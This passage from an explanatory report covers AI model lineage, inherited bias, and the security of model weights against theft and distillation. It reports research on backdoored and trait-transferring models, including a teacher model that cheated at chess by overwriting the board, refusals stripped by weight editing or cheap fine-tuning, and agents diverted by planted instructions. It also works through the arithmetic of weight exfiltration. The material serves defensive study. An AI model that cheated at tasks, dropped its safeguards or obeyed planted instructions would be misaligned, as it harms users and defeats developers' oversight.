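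DeepSeek also made smaller models by training Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models on R1's answers. According to *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which summarises that work, R1's censorship carries over to models distilled from it. But the source of the behaviour is sometimes unclear. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found little outright censorship in R1 through DeepSeek's official API, although an earlier study had found much more in the distilled Qwen models. Qwen's developer is also Chinese, so the difference could come from the base model, the training on R1's answers or how the two studies accessed the models.

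Removing a model's refusals doesn't necessarily remove its political slant. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko, 2026) compares a recent Qwen model with an "abliterated" copy, whose weights had been edited to suppress the internal pattern that produces refusals. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, scored answers from −1 for Beijing's position to +1 for Taipei's. The edited copy no longer refused questions about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, and its scores rose by 0.21 to 0.34. But it still agreed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China, whether Ko asked in English, simplified Chinese or traditional Chinese. A four-sentence system prompt had a much larger effect, raising the edited copy's scores to between 0.93 and 0.97. A deployer who knows about an inherited slant may therefore be able to override it with a short system prompt.

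### Traits passed through unrelated data

A model can also acquire a trait from training data that seems unrelated to that trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a design in which the experimenter tells a teacher model to be obsessed with, for example, cats, and has it continue sequences of numbers. A student model fine-tuned on those numbers sometimes starts to prefer cats too. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models when the teacher and student had the same base model.

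Their explanation for why a common base matters is mathematical, and a simplified version runs as follows. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, and acquiring the trait changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. On the prompts used for the transfer, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J is a matrix giving the rate at which each output changes with each weight. One small training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by

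s = η Jᵀ J Δ

where η is the size of the step. To see whether the student moves in the teacher's direction, multiply the two changes together:

s · Δ = η ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The result can't be negative, so the student does not move away from the change that gave the teacher its trait, even if the prompts are only about numbers. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the guarantee no longer holds. The inequality doesn't determine how much of the trait the student acquires.

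In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) showed that more worrying traits can pass this way. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name, then trained a student on the teacher's number sequences, which contained neither names nor French. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names. In a second experiment, the teacher cheated in every game against a chess program, for example by overwriting the position on the board. A student trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the same model without that training. In both experiments, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, which carry more information than the numbers alone, so training only on published text might produce a weaker effect.

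A common base turns out to be helpful rather than strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested small models that differed in known ways. They counted how many students came to favour the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did, and by how much:

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them, in percentage points |
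|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

The first four rows are for models with 160 million weights. In larger models, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of three animal preferences in either direction between Qwen and OLMo, an American open model.

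A record of a model's origin should therefore name both its base model and the models that generated its training data, especially when those models are related to the base model. Reading the data is unlikely to reveal that a trait is passing from one model to another. Some training methods can prevent this, but according to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), existing methods require the developer to know which trait to look for.

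### Safeguards that fine-tuning weakens

Safety training is easier to lose. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that a chat version of Meta's Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 0.3% of harmful requests. Fine-tuning it on Alpaca, a widely used and harmless set of instructions and answers, raised the figure to 16.1%, even though nobody had tried to remove the refusals. People can also remove refusals deliberately by editing the weights, as with Ko's Qwen model. A model distilled from a well-protected one may never acquire its protections.

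A favorable safety report on the base model is therefore weak evidence about the version the legal-software company gets from its supplier, and someone has to rerun the tests on that version. An unfavorable report is more informative because it identifies a specific fault to look for.

### Lineage in a recall

A company with a bill of materials for each product can search for a faulty base model, much as a carmaker uses its parts lists in a recall. But a product may contain only a descendant of the faulty model, so the company also needs lineage records to trace the model to its fine-tunes, then to merges and compressed copies of those, and finally to the products that use any of these models.

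The records only identify models that might have the flaw. Unlike a brake part that is the same in every car, each derived model has had different further training, so the company must test each one. Correcting the base model doesn't repair the models derived from it. Their makers have to repeat their fine-tuning on the corrected version, switch to another base or put a filter around the faulty model. The developer of an open-weight model may also not know whom to notify, since anyone can download the weights without becoming a customer.

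A model can take longer to replace when it is embedded in a larger system. DoorDash, the American food delivery company, told congressional investigators that it had 25 families of Chinese models in substantial use. It estimated that replacing one of these models, which was embedded in a larger system, could take up to six months, but that it could switch away from most of the others almost at once (IANS, *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI*, 2026).

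### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

A recall also depends on sellers of derived models disclosing which models they built on. Anysphere, the developer of the programming tool Cursor, launched a model called Composer 2 on 19 March 2026 without naming its base. Within about a day, an outside developer worked out from an API call that the base was Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The developer did not use the lineage tests described earlier.

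Moonshot confirmed on 20 March that Kimi K2.5 provided the foundation for Composer 2, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. Moonshot added that Cursor used the model under an authorised commercial partnership through Fireworks AI, which hosts and trains models. Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* reports that Anysphere then acknowledged the base model too. Anysphere's technical report names Kimi K2.5 as the starting point and describes further training on code, according to Constantin (2026) in *Cursor may drop Chinese AI models as India's Sarvam starts selling them*.

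Kimi K2.5's public licence allows commercial use, but a product built on the model or a derivative must prominently display the name "Kimi K2.5" if it has more than 100 million monthly users or earns more than $20 million a month. In November 2025, Anysphere announced annualised revenue of over $1 billion, or about $83 million a month, well above the revenue threshold. It is less clear whether Anysphere broke this requirement, because a commercial agreement can replace the terms of a public licence, and Moonshot described Cursor's use as authorised.

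The omission would have mattered for safety even if the licence had no such clause. If someone had found a backdoor in Kimi K2.5 on launch day, Cursor's customers would not have known that it concerned them. A customer with a policy against Chinese models could not have applied it either.

### The House committees' report

Composer 2 became one of three case studies in a congressional investigation. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China announced the investigation in April. They first wrote to Anysphere and Airbnb, and later added DoorDash. The committees' Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, released the results on 20 November 2026 (House Select Committee on China, *Joint Investigation Report*, 2026).

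In the report's foreword, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) compare Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen expect models to be harder to find, because a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products" whose makers never disclose where it came from.

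According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on infrastructure in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. The committees put the Chinese share of downloads from the leading site for open models at 41% over the preceding year. Downloads are a loose measure of use, but alternatives such as spending may be worse. Airbnb and DoorDash said they had paid nothing to any Chinese developer, so their use of these models would not show up in their spending.

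The committees attribute this to price, flexibility and performance. In the most recent independent ranking they reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. They also accuse Chinese developers of using American models' answers to copy them, and argue that Beijing uses cheap open models to make other countries dependent on its technology. Anysphere told them it plans to explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", but Constantin notes that the company has made no decision and set no timetable.

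Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the report's 12 recommendations include a standard for model provenance and an AI bill of materials, alongside proposed bans in federal work and critical infrastructure. The case for keeping such records is stronger than the case studies alone suggest, because a flaw in an American base model would be just as hard to trace through renamed products.

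### From country of origin to risk

Official evaluations provide some evidence on whether a Chinese origin makes a model dangerous. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of NIST that tests AI models, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many false or misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did.

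These differences matter to anyone choosing between the tested models, but they don't show that every Chinese model has the same weaknesses, and the tested versions are now more than a year old. A model may resist jailbreaks poorly simply because its developer spent less on safety training. The weakness affects customers the same way whatever its cause, but testing a model for it directly gives better evidence than the developer's nationality.

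Another concern is what a model can help its users do. The House committees say NIST identified the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu as the open-weight model most capable of cyberattacks. An American developer found that the model could build complete exploits, programs that take advantage of security flaws, without human help. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the report, the model's refusal rate fell from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6% after modifications costing an estimated $4,400. This is a serious risk, but it comes from combining high capability with public weights. An American open-weight model with the same skills would be as useful to attackers, and attackers would still have Zhipu's model if a company stopped using it.

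The committees also cite research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned a politically sensitive subject. The security company CrowdStrike reported such a result for DeepSeek's R1 in November 2025. R1 produced code with serious flaws 19% of the time in ordinary tests, and up to 27% when the prompt mentioned subjects such as Tibet. CrowdStrike's researchers thought this could be an unintended side effect of training the model to follow the Communist Party's line. If so, a model's origin can affect its security even if nobody planted a backdoor. A company would be unlikely to find the effect with standard coding tests, so here knowing the origin helps it decide what else to test.

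None of this evidence shows a deliberate backdoor in a Chinese model. The worry rests on motive and opportunity, since Chinese developers answer to a government that could order them to plant one. A Chinese origin is evidence of a backdoor only to the extent that models with backdoors are more likely than clean ones to be Chinese. Nobody knows the real figures, but suppose that one open model in 1,000 has a deliberate backdoor, and that such models are three times as likely as the others to come from China. Learning that a model is Chinese then raises the probability of a backdoor from 0.1% to about 0.3%. An increase of that size might lead a power grid operator to reject the model, but probably not a company that uses it to summarise contracts.

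CNAS (2026), a US think tank, argues that widespread adoption of Chinese systems spreads the Communist Party's ideology and security weaknesses "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". The inheritance experiments support part of this argument, but they are also evidence against judging models by country. Hu and colleagues studied an outside attacker who could only get documents into the training data, which developers everywhere collect from the public web. Ko's study included a model from the American company NVIDIA. The model judged the statement that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic true with a probability of 0.91 when it was written in the simplified characters used in mainland China, and 0.06 when it was written in the traditional characters used in Taiwan. NVIDIA lists data generated by Chinese developers' models among its training material, but Ko could not tell whether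 that caused the difference. It could also reflect Chinese text on the web, where passages about Taiwan used Beijing's terms 3.7 times as often in simplified characters as in traditional ones.

Where the user's data goes depends on who runs the model. *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a 2025 report by the House Select Committee on China, found that DeepSeek's own service sends Americans' data to China. A company that runs downloaded weights itself, by contrast, controls what leaves its machines. According to IANS, two House committees accept that hosting the models on American servers makes it much less likely that users' data will go straight to China. Julia Stoyanovich of New York University told Tech Policy Press that American commercial models also take in users' data, and that their developers don't say how they use it. A company that moves from a Chinese model on its own servers to an American developer's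 API may therefore share more data with outsiders.

The reassurance about local weights doesn't extend to agents. A model that can only return text cannot contact anyone, but an agent can run commands. The backdoor in Hu and colleagues' experiment used that ability to fetch and run an attacker's program, and the same kind of command could send files out. A company can reduce this risk by restricting which outside addresses the agent's machine may contact, even if it doesn't know where the model came from.

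## Keeping model weights from being stolen

Unlike a developer that releases its model's weights, one that keeps them confidential can monitor how people use the model, close accounts, and block a newly discovered jailbreak or take the model offline for every user. None of these controls work on a stolen copy of the weights, which the developer has no reliable way to recover.

### Why theft matters for safety

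Suppose the contract assistant runs on a closed model, and someone finds a jailbreak that makes the model help with cyberattacks. The developer can try to block the jailbreak on its own servers the same day. A gang that stole the weights a month earlier would never receive the fix, and it wouldn't need the jailbreak because it could fine-tune the refusals away. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that a thief could then redistribute the unrestricted model at scale.

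The weights are an attractive target because they contain the result of nearly all the expensive work. The US research organisation RAND (2024) cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Reproducing a model without its weights requires data, computing power and know-how, whereas a thief needs only computers to run the model and a description of its architecture, which they may be able to infer from the weights.

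Model weights have already leaked. In 2023, Meta shared its first Llama model with approved researchers, and a copy soon appeared on a public forum. Miqu-70B, the Mistral model in the lineage tests above, leaked through an employee of one of Mistral's early customers. Neither leak required breaking into the developer's servers, so a developer has to worry about everyone it trusts with a copy as well as hackers.

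### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security staff and people from the leading AI companies. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories. Some are ordinary hacking methods, such as exploiting outdated software or tricking an employee into revealing a password. Others include finding a forgotten, poorly protected copy, tampering with equipment before delivery, bribing staff and armed break-ins. The list also includes distillation, which weight security alone does not prevent.

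The researchers then defined five classes of attacker by the people, time and money behind an operation. Each security level is the protection needed against one class:

| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | Approximate size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
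| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the most capable state institutions | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Those institutions' top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

To decide which defences belong at each level, the experts scored how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A defence is first included at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for the attack it protects against. Eight of the attacks scored 1 for the three weaker classes but higher for states, so a company needs specific defences against these attacks only at SL4 or SL5.

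A score describes the chance that a single operation succeeds, and a valuable model may face many. If 20 groups each made one independent attempt with a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A risk that seems tolerable for one attempt may therefore be far too high over a model's lifetime.

The levels are based on expert judgement, which is least reliable for the most serious threats. The experts largely agreed about less capable attackers but disagreed about states, whose methods are mostly secret. RAND thinks its assessments may underestimate the threat, partly because many advanced operations never become public. A company's defences can also be too uneven to describe with a single number. For example, a company could have excellent defences against hackers but still be vulnerable to someone bribing a technician to steal the weights.

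### Reducing access to the weights

Most employees and programs that use a model need its answers but not its files. A developer can therefore keep the weights on a small number of machines, behind an interface that accepts requests and returns answers but has no command for copying the model. It can also require two people to approve any direct access to the files, so that one bribed or careless employee is not enough to leak the weights.

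Every additional copy of a model's weights makes them easier to steal. When a cloud company such as AWS hosts a closed model, the weights are also stored on its machines, so they are only as secure as the weaker of the two companies' defenses. Outside auditors who need direct access to the weights create a similar problem.

The usual kinds of encryption protect weights only while they are stored or sent between machines. A chip has to decrypt the weights to compute with them, and an attacker who controls the server might read them at that moment. Encryption in use is meant to prevent this. The weights arrive at the chip encrypted, and the chip decrypts them only inside memory that the rest of the server cannot read. The developer can withhold the decryption key until the chip supplies an attestation that it is running approved software.

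Current chips only partly protect model weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) points out that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on a protected area of the server's main processor to isolate memory, instead of controlling the isolation themselves. Commercial products of this kind also come with no guarantee against physical attacks on the hardware. Chip makers need years to add such features, so AI developers have to ask for them while a chip is still being designed.

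### The SL5 standard

The *SL5 Standard*, a preliminary draft from March 2026, is the most detailed public plan for protecting weights from the strongest states. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that worked with security staff from AI companies, former government officials and data centre operators. Acknowledged contributors include the security chief of OpenAI and the deputy security chief of Anthropic, but neither they nor their employers necessarily endorse the draft. It adapts dozens of controls from a NIST catalogue that high-security organisations already use.

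The design centres on "Weight Enclaves", isolated groups of machines that hold the most sensitive models. Only software that the company has tested and signed may run there, and nobody may write and run code interactively. Each enclave must fit inside one building. A larger research network surrounds the enclaves and has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. AI models can run experiments in confined parts of this network, where they have no direct access to the weights.

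The buildings follow US government rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. They have shielding against stray radio signals and pairs of interlocking doors that stop one person from following another inside. They allow no wireless devices and have windows only where a safety code requires them. At least two people with the highest of five staff clearance grades must be present at all times. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet people well enough against a hostile state, and leave open whether governments will have to help.

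A company cannot add all this to a finished data centre at short notice, so the draft covers only what developers must plan years ahead, mainly buildings, hardware and staff programmes. The Task Force wants leading developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so.

SL5 would be very inconvenient. Developers increasingly spread training across several sites, but enclaves aren't allowed to connect to each other directly over a network. Staff would have to carry large amounts of data between them on encrypted drives, which might make such training impossible. A public chatbot couldn't run on the SL5 network, because the network has no outside connections. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company that uses its best model internally to automate AI research. SL5 in this form would protect that model, but not the one behind the contract assistant.

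### Limiting how fast data can leave

Model weights are harder to steal because of their size. They can fill terabytes, while a model's answers are short pieces of text. The SL5 draft therefore requires hardware that limits how fast data can leave an enclave, which hinders the theft of weights much more than the delivery of answers. If the limit is built into the hardware, an attacker who controls every program inside the enclave still cannot raise it.

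The time needed to send the weights out is their size divided by the rate:

t = W / R

A model with a trillion weights at 16 bits each takes up 2 terabytes. Stealing it at 1 megabyte per second would take about 23 days, and at 10 kilobytes per second it would take over six years. Security staff would have that long to notice the theft, and after six years the model would probably be obsolete.

Compression reduces the margin. A thief can quantize the model before sending it, just as hosts do to save money:

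| Version sent | Size | Time at 1 MB per second | Time at 10 kB per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits per weight | 2 TB | 23 days | 6.3 years |
| 4 bits per weight | 500 GB | 5.8 days | 1.6 years |
| 2 bits per weight | 250 GB | 2.9 days | 9.5 months |

The 4-bit version would probably keep most of the model's ability, and the 2-bit version less. A thief may accept more damage than a commercial host would, because a damaged copy of the world's best model could still be better than anything else the thief could get. The thief could also repair some of the damage with further training. A developer should therefore calculate the cap from the smallest version worth stealing, not from the size of the file on its servers.

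The cap also has to leave room for the model's ordinary answers. A token of English text is about 4 bytes, so 10 kilobytes per second carries about 2,500 tokens per second. With answers of 500 tokens, that comes to about 430,000 answers a day, which might be enough for a research team but not for a popular chatbot. If a public service gave a billion such answers a day, it would send out about 2 terabytes daily, which is the size of the model. An attacker who could hide weights in 1% of that traffic would have the full model in 100 days, or the 4-bit version in 25.

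A large service also runs many copies of the model. If 20 sites each had a cap of 10 kilobytes per second, an attacker who controlled all of them could take a different twentieth of the weights from each and finish in under four months instead of six years. The developer therefore has to limit the combined rate across all sites.

The developer can recover some of the margin by compressing the answers, or by removing the model's reasoning before the text leaves the enclave, as Thiergart and colleagues suggest. Software can also check whether answers contain smuggled weights. But for a public service with heavy traffic, a cap on outgoing data mainly gives other defences time to detect the theft. It can't stop someone from walking out with a drive, which is one reason so much of the SL5 draft covers buildings and staff.

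### Where security stands

In July 2025, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for new institutions to govern AI, stated that no company met SL3. The position in December 2026 appears slightly better. On 4 December, the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below SL3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) gives the same rating.

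Brianna Rosen, a former US National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the *Financial Times* that neither fully met SL3. Rosen said this was well below what a company needs to defend against a state such as China. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies spend too little on security given the dangers they describe, and that the government should require them to do more.

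Anthropic disputed how the newspaper characterised the reviews, and said that RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. The objection is serious because an outsider cannot easily find out how many employees can read the weights, or whether a cap on outgoing data works. But Anthropic's own account is not much more reassuring about attacks by states. According to Faisal, the company said in an August 2026 risk report that its security was insufficient for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. It said that sophisticated insiders, and states that combine several previously unknown software flaws, were outside the scope of its current safeguards. It added that no leading developer met the necessary standard and that it was investing heavily to meet it. OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment from Reuters.

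The gap is consistent with what Anthropic had promised. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted a security standard meant to protect against criminals and other non-state groups. The standard included early limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access to weights, but it explicitly excluded the most sophisticated state attackers. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework uses RAND's levels to recommend how well the company should protect models with particular dangerous abilities. It also warns that one company's precautions are much less effective if its competitors don't take similar ones, since an attacker can choose the easiest target.

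A security test in September 2026 provides more direct evidence about one company. Three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) reports that they reached private code. A company may guard its weights much more closely than its code, but three people are still a much smaller team than the ten in RAND's third class. The test also suggests that RAND's scale may need revision, because a small team with a capable AI model can now do work that took a larger team in 2024. If so, a company that keeps its security unchanged will gradually fall to a lower level on that scale.

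### The case for open weights

Many researchers and companies think developers should publish weights. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #78*, describe an open letter from that summer on the importance of open-weight models. One argument for publishing weights is that it lets outsiders study a model much more thoroughly. Some researchers found DeepSeek's censorship in the weights of R1, and others traced model families by comparing hidden units. Both groups needed access to the weights. With a closed model, the public can only test its answers and read what the developer chooses to publish.

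Open weights also offer privacy, because the lawyer's firm could run a model on its own computers. The firm would not depend on a supplier that might raise its prices, change the model or withdraw it. In a 2024 report, NTIA weighed such benefits against the risks and concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, though it recommended that the government watch for signs of danger.

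These are good reasons to publish some models, but not to tolerate theft. A thief who keeps the weights secret gains the model's abilities, while the public gets none of the benefits of openness. A developer can also publish a closed model later if it turns out to be safe enough, but cannot take back a dangerous one it has already published. RAND's framework is compatible with openness, since it excludes models that are already public and RAND says that decisions to publish should depend on the risk.

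The disagreement is therefore mostly about which models are dangerous enough to keep closed, and who should decide. A developer's claim that secrecy protects the public deserves some scepticism, because the developer also has a commercial interest in keeping its best model secret, but the claim may still be true.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The power to withdraw a model can also be a problem for its users. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models the company had launched three days earlier. The order covered people inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. It did not explain the security concern in detail, according to the company's statement, which Willison reproduces.

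The US order did not require a general shutdown, according to CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to ensure it complied, and left its other models running. According to Stan's *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), the dispute concerned a jailbreak, and Anthropic called the government's response disproportionate.

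The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. According to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic promised in return to watch for security problems and fix them, to tell the government about malicious use, and to contribute to standards for later models.

If the jailbreak was as dangerous as the government feared, the episode shows the value of confidential weights. Anthropic could cut off every user almost overnight, which no developer can do with an open-weight model. If the government was wrong, customers lost access for more than two weeks over a concern the order did not explain. Either way, a government that can give the developer orders shares its power to withdraw a model.

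Some customers may not have known that they depended on the models. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, a note to businesses from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warns that export controls can affect internal tools and agents that automatically send requests to a restricted model. A contract assistant built on Fable 5 would have had to switch to another model or stop working. A law firm in Paris that ran an open-weight model on its own machines could have kept using it.

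### What secrecy buys when open models are months behind

The best open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by some months, and researchers told CBS News that China's embrace of open weights is narrowing its gap with the United States (*Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, 2026). If an open model will match a particular closed one in nine months, even perfect security against theft of the closed model would delay criminals' access to its abilities by at most nine months.

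A delay can still be valuable if people use it to prepare. When a new model is unusually good at finding software flaws, its developer can give software companies early access so they can repair many of the flaws before attackers have an equivalent tool. Nine months would help much less against biological weapons, since a new vaccine or better hospital ventilation can take years. A short lead also makes it easier to set a cap on outgoing data. At 10 kilobytes per second, stealing even the 2-bit version of the trillion-weight model would take slightly more than nine months, and by then it would no longer be worth stealing.

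Weight security doesn't stop competitors from learning how to build a similar model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a second RAND study, examines the techniques that make training more efficient. Between 2012 and 2023, these techniques halved the computing power needed for a given level of language performance about every eight months. If that rate continued and computing prices stayed the same, a model that cost $78 million to train would cost about $10 million two years later. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find these techniques harder to protect than weights, because they exist in code, documents, conversations and people's memories. An employee can pass on a technique without copying any files, which isn't possible with weights.

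The argument from the short lead is weakest for unreleased models, which can be well ahead of public ones. A state that stole a model able to automate AI research could use it to build better models, so its gain might grow over time instead of disappearing when the next open model came out. Thiergart and colleagues designed SL5 for this case. For a model that anyone can already match with a free download, the same precautions would protect the company's investment but do little for public safety.

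## Copying a model through its answers

Even if a company secures a model's weights perfectly, customers who buy access can copy much of what the model can do by saving its answers and training another model on them. Caps on outgoing data don't prevent this, because the company has to send out those answers to provide the service.

### Teacher and student

Distillation trains a student model on the answers of a teacher model. Suppose a rival of the legal-software company wants its own model to review contracts as well as a leading closed model does. It sends the closed model thousands of prompts about contracts, discards the poor answers, and fine-tunes its own model on the rest.

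During this training, the student receives a prompt x and the start of the teacher's answer, and assigns a probability p to each possible next token. The training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

L = − Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where yₜ is the token the teacher wrote at position t, and the sum runs over all the tokens in its answers. For example, if the teacher wrote "thirty" in a notice clause and the student gave that word a probability of 0.2, the word adds 1.6 to L. Once the student gives it a probability of 0.8, it adds only 0.2.

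In the distillation method that Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, a student model learns from the teacher model's probabilities for all the possible answers. An outsider using an API often gets only the text, which carries less information, so they need more examples. They can also ask the teacher to grade the student's answers and use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek used Claude for this kind of grading.

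DeepSeek has published some of the best evidence that distillation works. In January 2025 it reported results for Qwen and Llama models it had trained on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. The distilled Qwen model with 32 billion weights solved 72.6% of the problems in a hard American mathematics competition, compared with 47.0% when DeepSeek trained the same base model by reinforcement learning instead.

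But a student doesn't learn to do everything its teacher can. In 2023, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters liked the students' answers, but the students had mostly learned ChatGPT's style and improved little on tasks that the training data didn't cover. These students started from much weaker base models than today's, so they may have had less ability to build on. Still, a student is most likely to improve at the kinds of tasks in its training examples, and a small student may lack the capacity for all of a large teacher's knowledge.

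### Recovering the weights themselves

Distillation imitates a model's behaviour without revealing any of its weights. Working out the weights from the answers is much harder, but Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2024 that it was partly possible. In its last step, a language model multiplies a list of d internal numbers, h, by a matrix W to get a score for each of the V tokens in its vocabulary:

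z = W h

V is usually much larger than d, so the V scores can vary in only d independent ways. The researchers found d, which developers often keep secret, by collecting scores for many prompts and counting these independent ways. They also recovered W, apart from an unknown change of coordinates. This cost less than $20 for each of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage.

The method relied on APIs that returned detailed information about token scores, and OpenAI and Google restricted that information after the researchers warned them. The method also recovered only one layer, and a competitor would learn much more from distillation. In a model with 7 billion weights, a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, W would contain about 131 million weights, or less than 2% of the total.

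### The campaigns that Anthropic described

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of getting around this restriction through resellers and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted over 16 million exchanges with Claude: over 13 million by MiniMax, over 3.4 million by Moonshot and over 150,000 by DeepSeek.

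Anthropic said it had identified the three from IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, what other companies had seen on their own systems. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched metadata from Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's traffic was consistent with its published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

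In June, Anthropic told US senators about a larger campaign by Alibaba's Qwen lab, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*. It counted more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. By September the figure had grown to over 151 million for May to July, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). That account covers seven Chinese companies and gives totals for five of them, over periods of very different lengths:

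| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The other two companies are SenseTime and MiniMax. Anthropic says SenseTime bought saved conversations from data vendors. It believes MiniMax used a shell company to resell access to American models so that it could collect the models' answers. Anthropic also says Moonshot and DeepSeek used Claude to answer some of their own users.

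The June count could have included at most 28.8 million of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges. Either Alibaba's use rose to over 2 million exchanges a day after early June, or Anthropic later linked more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba. The second explanation is plausible because companies share resellers. Anthropic found that some accounts it attributed to Alibaba had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

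The totals are also a poor measure of how much a student model learned. Over one ten-day period, Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected, which produces fewer new examples than the count suggests. Even 151 million exchanges would cost little by the standards of AI development. If each answer had 1,000 tokens, at $25 per million tokens, the answers would cost about $3.8 million. Long prompts would add to the bill, but resellers often charge less than the official price.

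The public can read Anthropic's totals and its description of the evidence, but not the account records behind them. Anthropic says it has shared technical indicators with other AI companies and the authorities. Other developers have made similar complaints. Google reported an attack involving 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare. OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect answers, according to Just Security. These complaints make large-scale distillation more likely to have happened, but don't confirm Anthropic's figures.

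### The US agencies' advisory

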